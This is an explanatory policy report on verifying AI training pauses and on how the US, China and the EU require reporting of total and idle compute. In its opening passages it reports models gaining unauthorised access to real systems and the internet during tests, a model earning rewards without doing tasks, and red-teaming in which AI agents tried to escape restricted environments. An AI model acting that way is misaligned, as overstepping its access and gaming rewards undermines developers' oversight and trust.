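Within weeks of the letter, two companies announced pauses. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold then, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The company cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack abilities.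 According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused part of its development over safety concerns.

Anthropic's pause was also partial. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, reports that the company paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks on models it had not yet released, after discovering that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. (An environment is the simulated setting in which a model practises its tasks.) By the end of August most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting manual review.

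OpenAI stopped again in September, this time pausing training and internal use of its most capable models. It had noticed on 20 September that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. OpenAI resumed both activities on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to its remarks quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The models now train without live internet access and practise on stored copies of web pages.

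OpenAI did not explain in its August announcement what its chips did during the first pause. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety, which could mean chips, staff or both. OpenAI did move its safety and alignment jobs into the new secure environments first, so some computing capacity probably went to them. More is known about the second pause. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes "high-compute red-teaming", in which teams of AI agents tried to break out of the company's restricted environments. OpenAI did this testing before it restarted training, so at least some of its chips were in heavy use during the pause.

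The owner of a halted cluster could rent it out, use it to serve customers, or start a different training run under another name. In 11 days, 16,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation can do about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A short pause in one project can therefore free enough capacity to train another substantial model.

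A reliable report that the whole cluster had stood idle would rule out training on it, which is the best safety argument for recording idleness. But a report of busy chips would not have shown that either company broke its word, because neither had promised to leave its chips idle and both kept some training going. A developer could also continue the halted run on chips it rented elsewhere. And an 11-day pause fits easily between two quarterly declarations, so whether it appeared in the register would depend on how often companies had to report.

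Chips can be in use without producing progress. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Mythos Preview after it saw signs that the model was finding ways to earn rewards without doing the tasks. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month to repair them. Anthropic counts both as safety measures, but its chips were running during the three discarded days, and a freeze on changes doesn't have to leave any chips idle.

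A regulator also could not tell from idle chips why a company had stopped training. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that some commenters suspected AI companies might use safety as cover for training runs that were going badly, and that outsiders can hardly tell a safety pause from a failing run. The chips would be idle in both cases. The reason may not matter to a rival deciding whether to slow down, but it matters to a regulator that wants to know whether a company keeps its safety promises.

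Anthropic has said that coordination between companies should be verifiable, and it wants a lawful and effective mechanism for it as soon as possible. Outside checks are still at an early stage. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, which assess AI safety, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them that it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The two organisations had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Their review concerned security, and no outside body is known to have confirmed how OpenAI or Anthropic used its chips during the pauses.

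### Uses outside AI safety

A government might need computing capacity quickly. Suppose a health ministry wants 2,000 chips for a week to screen possible drugs during an epidemic. A list of spare capacity would let officials call the three or four providers most likely to have it, instead of calling every provider or ordering a company to drop its customers. The list would need to be recent and to give the chip model, the network and how soon the chips could start, since chips still in a warehouse would not be ready in time.

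Researchers could use capacity that is too scattered or too unreliable for a large training run. A university group that needs eight chips for a night doesn't need another 10,000 in the same building, and it can tolerate an interruption if its program saves its results often. A thousand such groups would need only 8,000 chips. However, learning that the chips exist is easier than arranging to use them. Somebody must agree a price, move the data and get permission from any tenant that has already paid for the chips. China's proposed compute bank would handle these arrangements directly, and a provider that wants to sell its spare time has a reason to join voluntarily.

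Electricity planners need to know total capacity to decide where to build power lines. As a rule of thumb, one megawatt supplies about 1,000 H100s, so the fleet's 86,000 available chips could draw about 86 megawatts at full load. The local grid must be able to meet that demand even if 30,000 of the chips are idle today. The 10,000 uninstalled chips will add another 10 megawatts once there is a building for them. Idle capacity matters for operating the grid from hour to hour. If customers took all 16,000 unsold chips on one morning, demand could rise by up to 16 megawatts, less whatever the idle machines were already drawing.

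Spare capacity matters most directly in industrial policy. A government that subsidises data centres wants to know whether companies use those it has already subsidised. If 30 per cent of the available chips in a region run nothing all year, another subsidy looks hard to justify. Officials would still have to find out why the chips are idle. If they are stranded, for example, better software or networks could help more than new buildings. A figure for one night would be almost worthless, because low use might only reflect a holiday.

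### Idle capacity or total capacity?

A serious objection to basing any safety policy on idle capacity is that a company can free busy chips by stopping the jobs running on them. The scheduler saves or ends the current job and loads another. Companies do this every day with low-priority jobs.

OpenAI's procedures suggest that it can also stop important work quickly. Its monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. Starting a large training run takes longer than stopping one, because engineers must load the data and test that the chips work together. But a company could prepare this in advance and switch within hours.

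Designing chips for one task offers only limited protection against their use for another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that developers could probably convert some inference chips to training without much effort. Classifying busy chips by their current use would therefore not prove that they couldn't be used for something else.

In August, new safety rules kept many of OpenAI's jobs with Astra on hold while engineers moved them to more secure environments. A company trying to hide a training run would have no reason to follow such rules, so this delay doesn't show that switching is slower.

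Counting only idle chips could badly mislead a regulator. In the example fleet, a regulator who knew only about the 16,000 unsold chips would think the provider needed 183 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, when it would need only 34 days with all 86,000 available chips. A developer that kept every chip busy would declare no idle capacity, even though it could do more computing than a provider with thousands of unsold machines.

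Those who favour measuring idle capacity can answer that it shows what a company can do without displacing paying work. If a cloud provider took 16,000 chips from its customers, they would lose service, complain and perhaps sue, and a regulator could hear about it without any register. Using idle chips would not disrupt any customer's service, so the amount of idle capacity shows how much computing a company could do without drawing such complaints.

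If the provider charges $2 an hour for each chip, the 7 million chip-hours behind a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost it about $14 million in lost rent, and a run of 10^26 FLOP about $140 million. That loss might deter a small provider, but it would not deter a large AI developer that thought the model was worth billions. A developer that uses its own chips would also have no outside customers to complain, because it would be displacing its own research, and only its staff would know.

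The objection therefore succeeds if the goal is to prevent unannounced training. A regulator should first find out how many chips a company controls and where they are, and then try to learn what large jobs they run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes locating all the chips and monitoring their use, starting with whether they are training new models or running existing ones. Idle chips matter in this system mainly because inspectors must be able to account for them.

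Total and spare capacity are closer in importance when the concern is how many copies of a finished model a company could run. Total capacity sets the maximum, while spare capacity sets how many copies the company could add quickly without cutting off its users. A regulator worried about a deliberate attack should look at the total, since an attacker would be willing to cut users off. The spare figure is more informative for a regulator worried that a company will expand a new service faster than it can monitor it.

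To confirm a pause, other parties need to know the total computing capacity, so that a run can't move to chips they don't know about, and the status of the cluster that stopped. The case for knowing about spare capacity is much stronger in emergencies and research, where the purpose is to avoid taking chips from people who are using them. The exception is an emergency so grave that a government would requisition chips from paying customers, in which case it would want a list of every chip in the country.

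## What have the United States and China asked compute owners to report?

In 2023 the United States ordered holders of very large AI clusters to report them to the government. The order covered total rather than spare capacity, which is what a regulator needs to know first if it is worried about unannounced training runs. China has paid more attention to capacity that owners can't fully use, and is building a network where providers can list and sell it. The network mainly covers the spare capacity that providers choose to offer.

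### The order to report large clusters

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from two groups (Federal Register 2023, section 4.2). Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, had to describe their training, their security measures and the results of certain safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report its existence, location and total available computing power. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* described this as a call to register large clusters with the government.

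The order set its threshold by a cluster's theoretical maximum capacity, so "computing power available" meant total rather than spare capacity. A company with a large cluster would have reported the same figure during a training run as on a day when every chip was idle.

At first, the duty applied to clusters that had all their machines in one data centre, a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. Reaching that maximum would take about 101,000 H100 chips at their 16-bit peak.

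On 26 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, sent a single mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning these models. In September it proposed to replace the survey with regular reporting.

### How the 2024 rule would have worked

The proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, would have required a report for two activities. One was a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The other was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and a network faster than 300 gigabits per second. A cluster with a maximum of exactly 10^20 operations per second, at 40 per cent utilisation, would reach the training limit in 29 days.

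BIS raised the network speed threshold in its definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. The machines only had to be "transitively connected", so if machine A had a fast link to B and B had one to C, all three belonged to the same cluster. Machines in two buildings with a fast enough link between them could therefore have counted as one cluster. The rule also measured peak speed "without sparsity", which excluded the higher figures that chip makers often advertise for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros.

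Suppose a company planned to take over a cluster of 120,000 H100s in September 2025. Notifications were due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, and each had to include plans for the following six months, so the company would have had to email BIS by 15 April, about five months before it had the cluster. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. It would have had 14 days to supply anything missing from its answers and seven days to respond to any requests for clarification.

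When it published the proposal, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, which is about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, or roughly two months of one employee's time. Most of that time would probably have gone to questions about models and safety tests. A question about average chip use might have added little work, because job-scheduling software already records which chips have a job.

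The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software would come to depend on advanced AI models, so the government needed to know how many companies were developing such models or had the hardware to do so, and whether it should encourage more development. In BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo presented the rule as a way to keep pace with new AI technology to strengthen defence and national security.

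BIS didn't propose any questions about idle chips, though the same reasoning could have supported them. A government that wants to know what industry could produce in a crisis has reason to ask about unused machines.

### A count of capacity, without use

The rule required BIS's questions to address the training of dual-use foundation models and its security, the ownership and protection of the models' weights, the results of safety tests, and other information about the models' safety or about risks to national security. None of these topics concerned how heavily a cluster was used. Most of them wouldn't have applied to a cloud provider that trained no models of its own.

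BIS could have asked a company what share of its chips had run a job in the past quarter, because its questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics and the last topic was broad. But the rule didn't require BIS to ask this, and it didn't define idle capacity.

The timetable could have let an idle cluster drop out of the reports. A company with nothing new to report had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters, and could then stop until it had another activity to report. The listed activities were starting a very large training run and acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster, and it was unclear whether keeping an existing cluster counted. If it did not, a company that built a cluster of 120,000 chips and left it idle would have sent seven short confirmations over the next 21 months and then stopped reporting. BIS may have intended otherwise, because its introduction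 to the rule described a duty that lasted as long as a company met the reporting requirements.

The example fleet would have fallen below the threshold even if its 86,000 available chips formed one cluster, so the provider would have had nothing to report. Those chips have a combined 16-bit peak of about 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Adding the 4,000 chips in repair and the 10,000 uninstalled ones would bring the total to 9.89 × 10^19, still just below the threshold.

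However, the rule didn't specify a precision. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and developers can use 8-bit numbers for much of a training run. If BIS counted 8-bit operations, the 86,000 chips would reach about 1.7 × 10^20 per second and the provider would have had to report them. The threshold could therefore have been about 100,000 H100s or about 50,000, depending on how BIS interpreted "for AI training".

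Companies could also have stayed below the threshold without hiding anything. A company with four separate clusters of 75,000 H100s would own 300,000 chips, but no single cluster would reach 10^20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. The company would have had to report a training run above 10^26 operations on any one of the clusters, but not the clusters themselves.

The rule was less clear about who had to report than about how much computing capacity had to be reported. It covered any individual in the United States, as well as American citizens, permanent residents and companies, including the companies' foreign branches. If a leasing fund owned a cluster that a cloud provider operated, both might have reported it, because the fund had acquired it and the provider had arguably come into possession of it.

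BIS asked the public to comment by 11 October 2024 on whether companies should report every quarter, where the thresholds should be, and how officials should collect and store information that BIS called "extremely sensitive". It planned to treat the answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act.

### The end of the American duty

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked 78 orders and memoranda on subjects from climate policy to immigration. In the same order, he told two senior advisers to review the actions agencies had taken under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. He confirmed the revocation to Congress in a letter of 17 March, which accompanies the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive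 Orders and Actions* (2025).

The proposed rule had not taken effect by then, and no final version is known. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). BIS therefore never received the quarterly notices. It did collect answers to its survey of January 2024, but the industry was much larger by the end of 2026.

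The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports, but it did not amend the Defense Production Act. A later administration could use the Act to ask for them again if Congress keeps it in force.

### Electricity instead of chips

Most of the newer American proposals concern what data centres take from the local grid and water supply. Senator Mark Warner introduced the most detailed one, S.5054, on 21 July 2026. He argued in the Senate that communities should know what they are agreeing to before they bear the costs of AI (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

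The US Senate bill would cover any data centre with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, except those that serve only the federal government. By the usual rule of thumb, that is enough power for about 25,000 H100s, a quarter of the number at the 2024 threshold. But the bill would also cover data centres with no AI chips, so a bank's record-keeping centre could have to report while several smaller AI sites did not.

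Each year, operators would report the electricity "contracted for or consumed" in each month, the year's peak demand, and the centre's water use, backup generators and long-term power contracts. They would send the report to the state government if the state had chosen to collect such reports, and otherwise to the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency. The two agencies would publish the reports each year.

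Officials would learn little about idle chips from these figures. The phrase "contracted for or consumed" seems to let an operator report the electricity it has agreed to buy, which doesn't change when its chips sit idle. The contracts could show unused power, but a centre can have unused power without having idle chips. The figures would also be old. A report on the calendar year 2027 would be due by the end of 2028, so officials might wait 23 months to learn how much electricity a centre used in January 2027.

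A better clue would come from the forecast that operators must file at least 180 days before a new centre opens. If an operator forecast that a centre would use 600,000 megawatt-hours in its first year and then reported using 300,000, officials would know that the centre was well behind its plan. They would know which operator to ask about the shortfall, but they couldn't tell from the figures whether the centre had too few customers, too few chips or a late grid connection.

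The bill would not require operators to report anything about chips, but its enforcement is stronger than the 2024 rule's. Operators that negligently failed to report could pay up to $50,000 a day. Knowing failures and false reports could cost up to $100,000 a day, about what 2,100 chips earn in a day when rented at $2 an hour each. Authorities could request the electricity company's records to check a report. Operators could not use nondisclosure agreements to withhold information the law required, but they could still use them to protect everything else, including the number of chips in a building and how busy they were.

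The bill's tax provisions come closer to requiring information about how a data centre is used. Under bonus depreciation, businesses can often deduct a large part of the cost of new equipment immediately. Warner would withhold this benefit from AI data centres unless they met a high environmental standard. His definition of an AI data centre requires at least one GPU, and at least 20 per cent of the structure must be "used for developing or operating artificial intelligence". It doesn't specify whether the 20 per cent is measured by floor space, electricity or computing time. If tax officials chose computing time, a building full of idle GPUs might not count as an AI data centre and could keep the deduction.

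Senator Richard Durbin had introduced a similar reporting bill in March, the U.S. Senate's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). According to PolicyRisk's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026*, operators of sites with a peak demand of at least 25 megawatts would report monthly energy and water use, with projections for the next five years. States would collect the reports and pass anonymised totals to the federal government. A state official might notice that one site used far less power than planned, but a federal official who saw only the totals could not.

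Miller (2026), in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*, reported that lawmakers in more than a dozen states had introduced bills to stop public bodies from signing nondisclosure agreements that hide large data-centre projects. By 21 August, only Delaware's legislature had passed such a bill. These bills could help residents learn that a company plans to build a data centre, but they do not cover whether its chips later stand idle.

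The licensing rule that the Commerce Department issued in November 2026 concerns chips and applies to much smaller amounts of computing power than the 2024 proposal. But its purpose is to control who may use American chips abroad, so the department has little reason to act on idle ones.

### China's surplus

China became interested in idle machines after building too many data centres. Reuters reported in July 2025 that a building rush, much of it supported by local governments, had left the country with more computing capacity than it could sell. Sources told Reuters that data centres were using only about 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, had begun a national assessment of the industry.

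The meaning of those percentages depends on what officials measured. The example fleet uses 22.4 per cent of its peak arithmetic capacity, although 65 per cent of its available chips are running a job. The reported 20 to 30 per cent could therefore describe a fairly busy provider if officials measured arithmetic, but it would mean that most of the hardware was idle if they measured the share of chips running a job. The 36.8 per cent in Guo's later column shows an improvement only if both figures use the same measure.

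National capacity figures have a similar problem. Huanqiu's *互联互通推动算力随需获取* (2025) gives China's total at the end of 2024 as 280 exaFLOP/s, of which 90 was for AI. China Daily reported 2,185 exaFLOP/s of AI capacity for June 2026, up 177 per cent in a year, which implies about 789 in June 2025. AI capacity would have had to grow almost ninefold in six months to reach that level. More likely, the later figures count faster, less precise operations. If officials measured capacity in use one way and total capacity the other, the share in use they calculated could be several times too high or too low.

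The surplus existed while demand for AI computing was rising quickly. In China News Service's *中国工信部解读缘何力推算力互联互通* (2025), the industry ministry lists low utilisation, difficulty coordinating different kinds of machines in different places, and supply that doesn't match demand as problems. Idle chips in a distant province may not run the software that a company in Shanghai uses.

### A network for selling spare machines

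On 30 May 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025), an action plan for interconnecting computing power. By the end of 2026 China was to have common standards, identifiers and rules, and to have connected the "public computing power" of its leading providers. By 2028 the ministry wants to have connected almost all such capacity in the country. CGTN (2025) describes the aim as making public computing power easier to use, regardless of who provides it or what technology it runs on. The plan doesn't define "public", but from this description it seems to mean capacity on offer to outside users, including capacity that private companies own.

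Each computing resource in the network is to have a standard code recording its owner, industry, location, type and specification. A provider with spare chips would register them and obtain a code. A platform would check their status through an automatic query, and customers could search for the kind of chips they need. The platform would match the customer with suitable chips, move the job and its data to those machines, and record the use for payment. The ministry suggests selling time in "card-hours", each equal to the use of one accelerator for an hour. If the example provider listed its 16,000 unsold chips for a day, it would offer 384,000 card-hours.

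The ministry wants codes for physical resources and for virtual ones, such as software containers and the interfaces through which customers send requests to a model. One accelerator could therefore support several entries at once, whereas it would have only one serial number. The platform could still match customers with places to run their jobs, but officials could not work out how many accelerators exist by counting the entries.

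The ministry also wants platforms to detect the state of computing resources and find them in real time. This matters most for idleness and is technically harder than issuing codes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *面向算力互联网的算力标识符体系设计*, proposed a new system of identifiers for the network because traditional ones were weak at describing resources, locating them and tracking changes in real time. Most of these researchers work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state research institute that started the trial network with the three big telecoms operators in May 2025. Their article appeared in February 2026, so the design was still under discussion in the year the ministry had set as the deadline for a fairly complete system.

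### Is reporting compulsory in China?

Joining the network appears to be voluntary. The ministry's plan "encourages" providers to open an interface that lets others query the status of their resources. It sets no penalty for refusing, and it calls for rules on how providers leave the network as well as how they join. But the plan is also an instruction to officials, who have a target for connecting the leading providers. A state-owned telecoms operator might well treat the encouragement as an order.

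In March 2026 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization and the city's communications administration invited organisations to build industry nodes, platforms that would pool the computing resources of one industry. The applicant that built a node needed registered capital of at least 50 million yuan, and the operator generally needed a telecoms licence. Each node was to obtain its codes from a national node, which the ministry had already built. Applying was voluntary, and the only penalty in the notice was that organisations that submitted false material could not apply again.

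A few months later, the Shanghai Data Bureau invited suppliers to its platform, and they too could choose whether to join. Those that joined had to report their data and provide a stable service, normally under an agreement of at least a year.

At least some reporting of computing capacity appears to be compulsory in China, since Shanghai's 2025 survey and the industry ministry's automated monitoring in 2026 both began with official orders. If the monitoring also covers idle chips, China has a compulsory count of them, although owners can choose whether to offer idle capacity to others.

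The national node was working by March 2026, but no published figure appears to show how much idle capacity the network has sold. In April the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) still described incompatible hardware, slow networks and poor matching of supply with demand as growing limits on the industry. In June Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026) set a target of 100,000 "P" of AI computing that the city could schedule by 2027, with more than 10,000 companies using computing power. One P is one petaFLOP/s, or 10^15 FLOP/s, so the target is 10^20 FLOP/s. The United States had used the same figure as its reporting threshold for a single cluster.

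### Oversight and trade

The American rule would have covered at most 15 companies and asked them about their largest clusters. The Chinese network is meant to include thousands of machines that are too few or too scattered for a very large training run. BIS could learn where a dangerous model might come from without knowing what software ran on the chips, but a customer of the Chinese network needs that information to rent one.

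The table shows how the main measures would apply to the example fleet if all the available chips formed one cluster at one site in the country concerned.

| Measure | Status at the end of 2026 | What the provider would report | What officials could learn about its 44,000 idle chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed US rule of 2024 | Never made final | No cluster if BIS counted 16-bit operations; total capacity if it counted 8-bit ones | Nothing, unless BIS added a question |
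| S.5054 | Introduced in the US Senate | Monthly electricity, peak demand and an opening forecast | Whether the site used less power than planned |
| Durbin's bill | Introduced in the US Senate | Monthly energy use and five-year projections | Much the same for state officials; less for federal ones |
| China's computing network | Partly built | The resources it chose to offer | The state of up to 16,000 unsold chips |

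Companies' reasons to report accurately would also differ. A provider that offers chips for sale wants customers to find them, and customers will complain if the chips are not available. It has less reason to list chips it hopes to sell at a better price elsewhere, or to admit that nobody wants its oldest chips. A local government that subsidised a data centre may prefer a high utilisation figure. In the United States, a company reporting to BIS would have gained no customers by answering accurately, so the government would have depended on penalties and checks.

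A market's operator also has no reason to look for the other 28,000 idle chips in the fleet, because the provider can't sell them. One advantage of the American proposal was that it would have required companies to notify BIS of clusters they planned to acquire or develop within six months. If the fleet had been a little larger, BIS could have learned about the 10,000 uninstalled chips before anyone switched them on.

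## What does Europe's compulsory data-centre database show?

Since 2024, data-centre operators in the European Union have had to file yearly figures with a central database. The system exists to improve energy efficiency, so it has no field for idle chips, but two of its fields together give a rough measure of how heavily a data centre's equipment is used. It is still the fullest working example of compulsory reporting. The American reporting rule never took effect, and China's computing network lists mainly what providers choose to sell.

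### Who reports, and when

The duty comes from the Energy Efficiency Directive, which the EU revised in 2023. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. A delegated regulation is a law that the European Commission, the EU's executive, writes using powers from an earlier act.

Operators must report on every data centre with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Installed IT power demand is the total nominal power demand of the servers, storage and network equipment in the centre's computer rooms. By the usual rule of thumb, about 500 H100s would reach the threshold. The threshold in Senator Warner's bill is 50 times as high. Both apply whether or not a centre has any AI chips.

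The Regulation requires the building's operator to report. The operator can be a company running a centre for its own needs, a firm that provides customers with servers, or a colocation operator whose customers install their own machines. In the hypothetical case of the biotechnology firm, the operator that supplies power and guards but never logs in to the machines would have to file. It could collect figures from its customers, if necessary through an anonymous internal system. The operator names the owner of the data centre on the form, but not the owner of the chips, so the leasing fund would not appear.

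Operators filed the first reports by 15 September 2024, and reports have been due by 15 May each year since 2025. Each report covers the previous calendar year, so an operator whose cluster stood idle in January 2027 could wait until May 2028 to send that year's figures. Centres that serve only a member state's defence and civil protection are exempt, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026).

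### A utilisation rate from two fields

Officials can calculate a centre's utilisation rate from its installed IT power demand and the energy its IT equipment used:

utilisation rate = IT energy used in the year ÷ (installed IT power demand × 8,760 hours).

This is the power ratio from the second section, applied to a whole building. Operators normally measure the energy at the uninterruptible power systems, the battery equipment that keeps servers running through a power cut. The figure therefore leaves out most of the electricity used for cooling.

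Suppose the example fleet's 86,000 available chips are in one European data centre, each with a nominal demand of 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server and network. Suppose too that technicians have taken the 4,000 chips in repair out of the building. The operator reports 86,000 kilowatts. The chips in repair and the 10,000 uninstalled chips don't count, because the definition covers only equipment in the computer rooms.

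If each running chip draws 700 watts on average and each idle one 200 watts, the IT equipment draws 45.2 megawatts. Over a year it uses about 396 million kilowatt-hours out of a possible 753 million, a utilisation rate of 53 per cent. Officials who subtracted this rate from 100 would conclude that 47 per cent of the equipment was idle, when in fact 35 per cent of the available chips were idle.

Officials can't correct the error with a standard factor, because very different fleets can produce the same two numbers. The power figures in this table are assumptions.

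| Fleet of 86,000 chips | Running chips | Idle chips | Average IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example fleet | 56,000 at 700 watts | 30,000 at 200 watts | 45.2 MW |
| Every chip busy with light work | 86,000 at 526 watts | None | 45.2 MW |
| Heavier work, more efficient idle machines | 45,750 at 900 watts | 40,250 at 100 watts | 45.2 MW |

The rate also combines accelerators with all other IT equipment. A centre with 10 megawatts of busy ordinary servers and 10 megawatts of idle accelerators could file the same figures as one with idle servers and busy accelerators. Officials might guess which centres hold many accelerators by dividing installed power by computer-room floor area, which operators also report, because AI racks usually draw much more power than ordinary ones in the same space. But this would not show which accelerators were running.

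An operator that can't determine its installed demand may instead report its rated load, the largest IT power demand that the building's power and cooling systems can support. If the example centre could support 100 megawatts, the same energy use would give a rate of 45 per cent instead of 53. The operator must state which figure it used, so officials can at least avoid directly comparing rates calculated in different ways.

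A yearly figure also hides short stoppages. Suppose all 86,000 chips stopped for 11 days, the length of OpenAI's second pause, and drew 200 watts each. The centre would use about 7.4 million fewer kilowatt-hours, and its utilisation rate would fall from 52.6 to 51.6 per cent. Losing one medium-sized customer could have the same effect.

The rate is more useful for finding extreme cases. Idle machines still draw some power, so a centre that reported 10 per cent for two years in a row would probably have a lot of equipment switched off. A government that had subsidised the centre would then know to question it. The 2024 American rule would not have allowed even this crude check.

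### Server capacity without accelerators

The Regulation also requires operators to report "ICT capacity for servers", which sounds closer to a count of computing power. Operators add up their servers' performance ratings from SERT, the Server Efficiency Rating Tool, which runs a standard set of tasks on a server and measures its performance and power use. The total depends on what the servers can do, so it would be the same even if they all sat idle all year.

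SERT mainly tests a server's ordinary processors, memory and storage. The European Commission's text does not mention GPUs or accelerators, and one method it allows is to look up a server's rating by its central processor's part number. Under that method, a server with eight H100s could get the same rating as an ordinary server with the same two central processors. The eight H100s have a combined peak of about 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Two mainstream server processors reach about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s by the Beijing glossary's rough conversion, so the AI server could do around 2,000 times as much arithmetic for the same rating.

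The Regulation accepts SERT performance "or equivalent", which might let operators use a rating that includes accelerators. But it doesn't require them to, and a total that included GPUs at some centres but not others would be hard to interpret.

Even for ordinary servers, two operators with identical machines could report different capacities. They may use the look-up table, a manufacturer's figure, an interpolation between configurations the manufacturer has declared, or an estimate from a large set of measurements. If no recognised method exists, they use the declared configuration closest to their own.

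Coverage is also incomplete, because operators have to include only servers installed after the Regulation took effect in June 2024. A centre that installed all its servers in 2023 could therefore report no server capacity. Operators must also estimate how much of the computer-room floor their figure covers.

The date of the count is also unclear. The Regulation requires a count of equipment in place on 31 December of "the reporting year", but elsewhere it uses that term for the year in which the report is due. Under a literal reading, a report due in May would have to describe the servers in place the following December. The Commission presumably meant the December before the report is due.

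Operators also report how much data enters and leaves the centre over the year. Heavy traffic suggests that at least some machines are busy, but they may also be busy when traffic is light, because a training run can continue for weeks on data already in the building.

### How many operators comply?

*How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026), an article for the journalism group Investigate Europe, gives the EU's figures as of April 2026. About 770 facilities had reported, 36 per cent of those that should have. That implies about 2,140 eligible facilities, of which nearly 1,400 had not reported. The Commission considered only 80 per cent of the reported data accurate and reliable. If the unreliable data were spread evenly, the database would hold reliable data for about 29 per cent of what it was meant to cover.

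Another round of reports was due in May, so the share may have risen since. It is also a share of facilities rather than capacity. One centre of 86 megawatts has as much installed power as 172 centres of 500 kilowatts, so the missing facilities could hold a small part of Europe's computing capacity or most of it.

The rules allowed some of the early gaps. In the first report, an operator with technical difficulties could omit several figures, including the energy used by IT equipment, if it explained why. Officials can't calculate a utilisation rate without that energy figure. Unlike Warner's bill, the Regulation itself sets no penalty for failing to report.

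The low response suggests that a register of idle chips could also be incomplete. Most operators had not filed their figures, even though they already need electricity meters to run and bill for a data centre. Counting idle chips would often require information from tenants as well. But a register limited to the largest clusters would cover far fewer companies, and an authority could telephone 15 operators about missing reports more easily than 1,400.

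### Keeping individual figures secret

Article 5 of the Regulation gives the Commission access to all the figures, and each member state access to those from its own territory. The Commission and member states must keep every figure about an individual data centre confidential and treat it as commercially sensitive under the EU's laws on public access to documents and environmental information. Officials can therefore calculate a particular centre's utilisation rate, but outsiders can't get the figures from them to check it.

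The public can see totals and averages for each country and for the whole EU. These include total installed IT power, total energy use and average power usage effectiveness (PUE), a standard measure of a data centre's efficiency:

PUE = total energy used by the data centre ÷ energy used by its IT equipment.

These totals are enough to estimate a national utilisation rate. Suppose a country's reporting centres have 400 megawatts of installed IT power, use 2.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year and have an average PUE of 1.3. Their IT equipment would then use about 1.92 billion kilowatt-hours out of a possible 3.5 billion, or 55 per cent.

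This estimate tends to be slightly too low because the published average PUE gives more weight to centres that use more energy in total. For example, if two centres each use 100 million kilowatt-hours and have PUEs of 1.25 and 2, their IT equipment uses 80 million and 50 million, or 130 million in total. Their weighted average PUE is 1.625, and dividing their combined 200 million kilowatt-hours by it gives only about 123 million.

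The database shows averages for a type or size category only if at least three data centres belong to it, but the Regulation sets no such minimum for national totals. If a small country had only two reporting centres, each operator could subtract its own energy use from the national total to find the other's.

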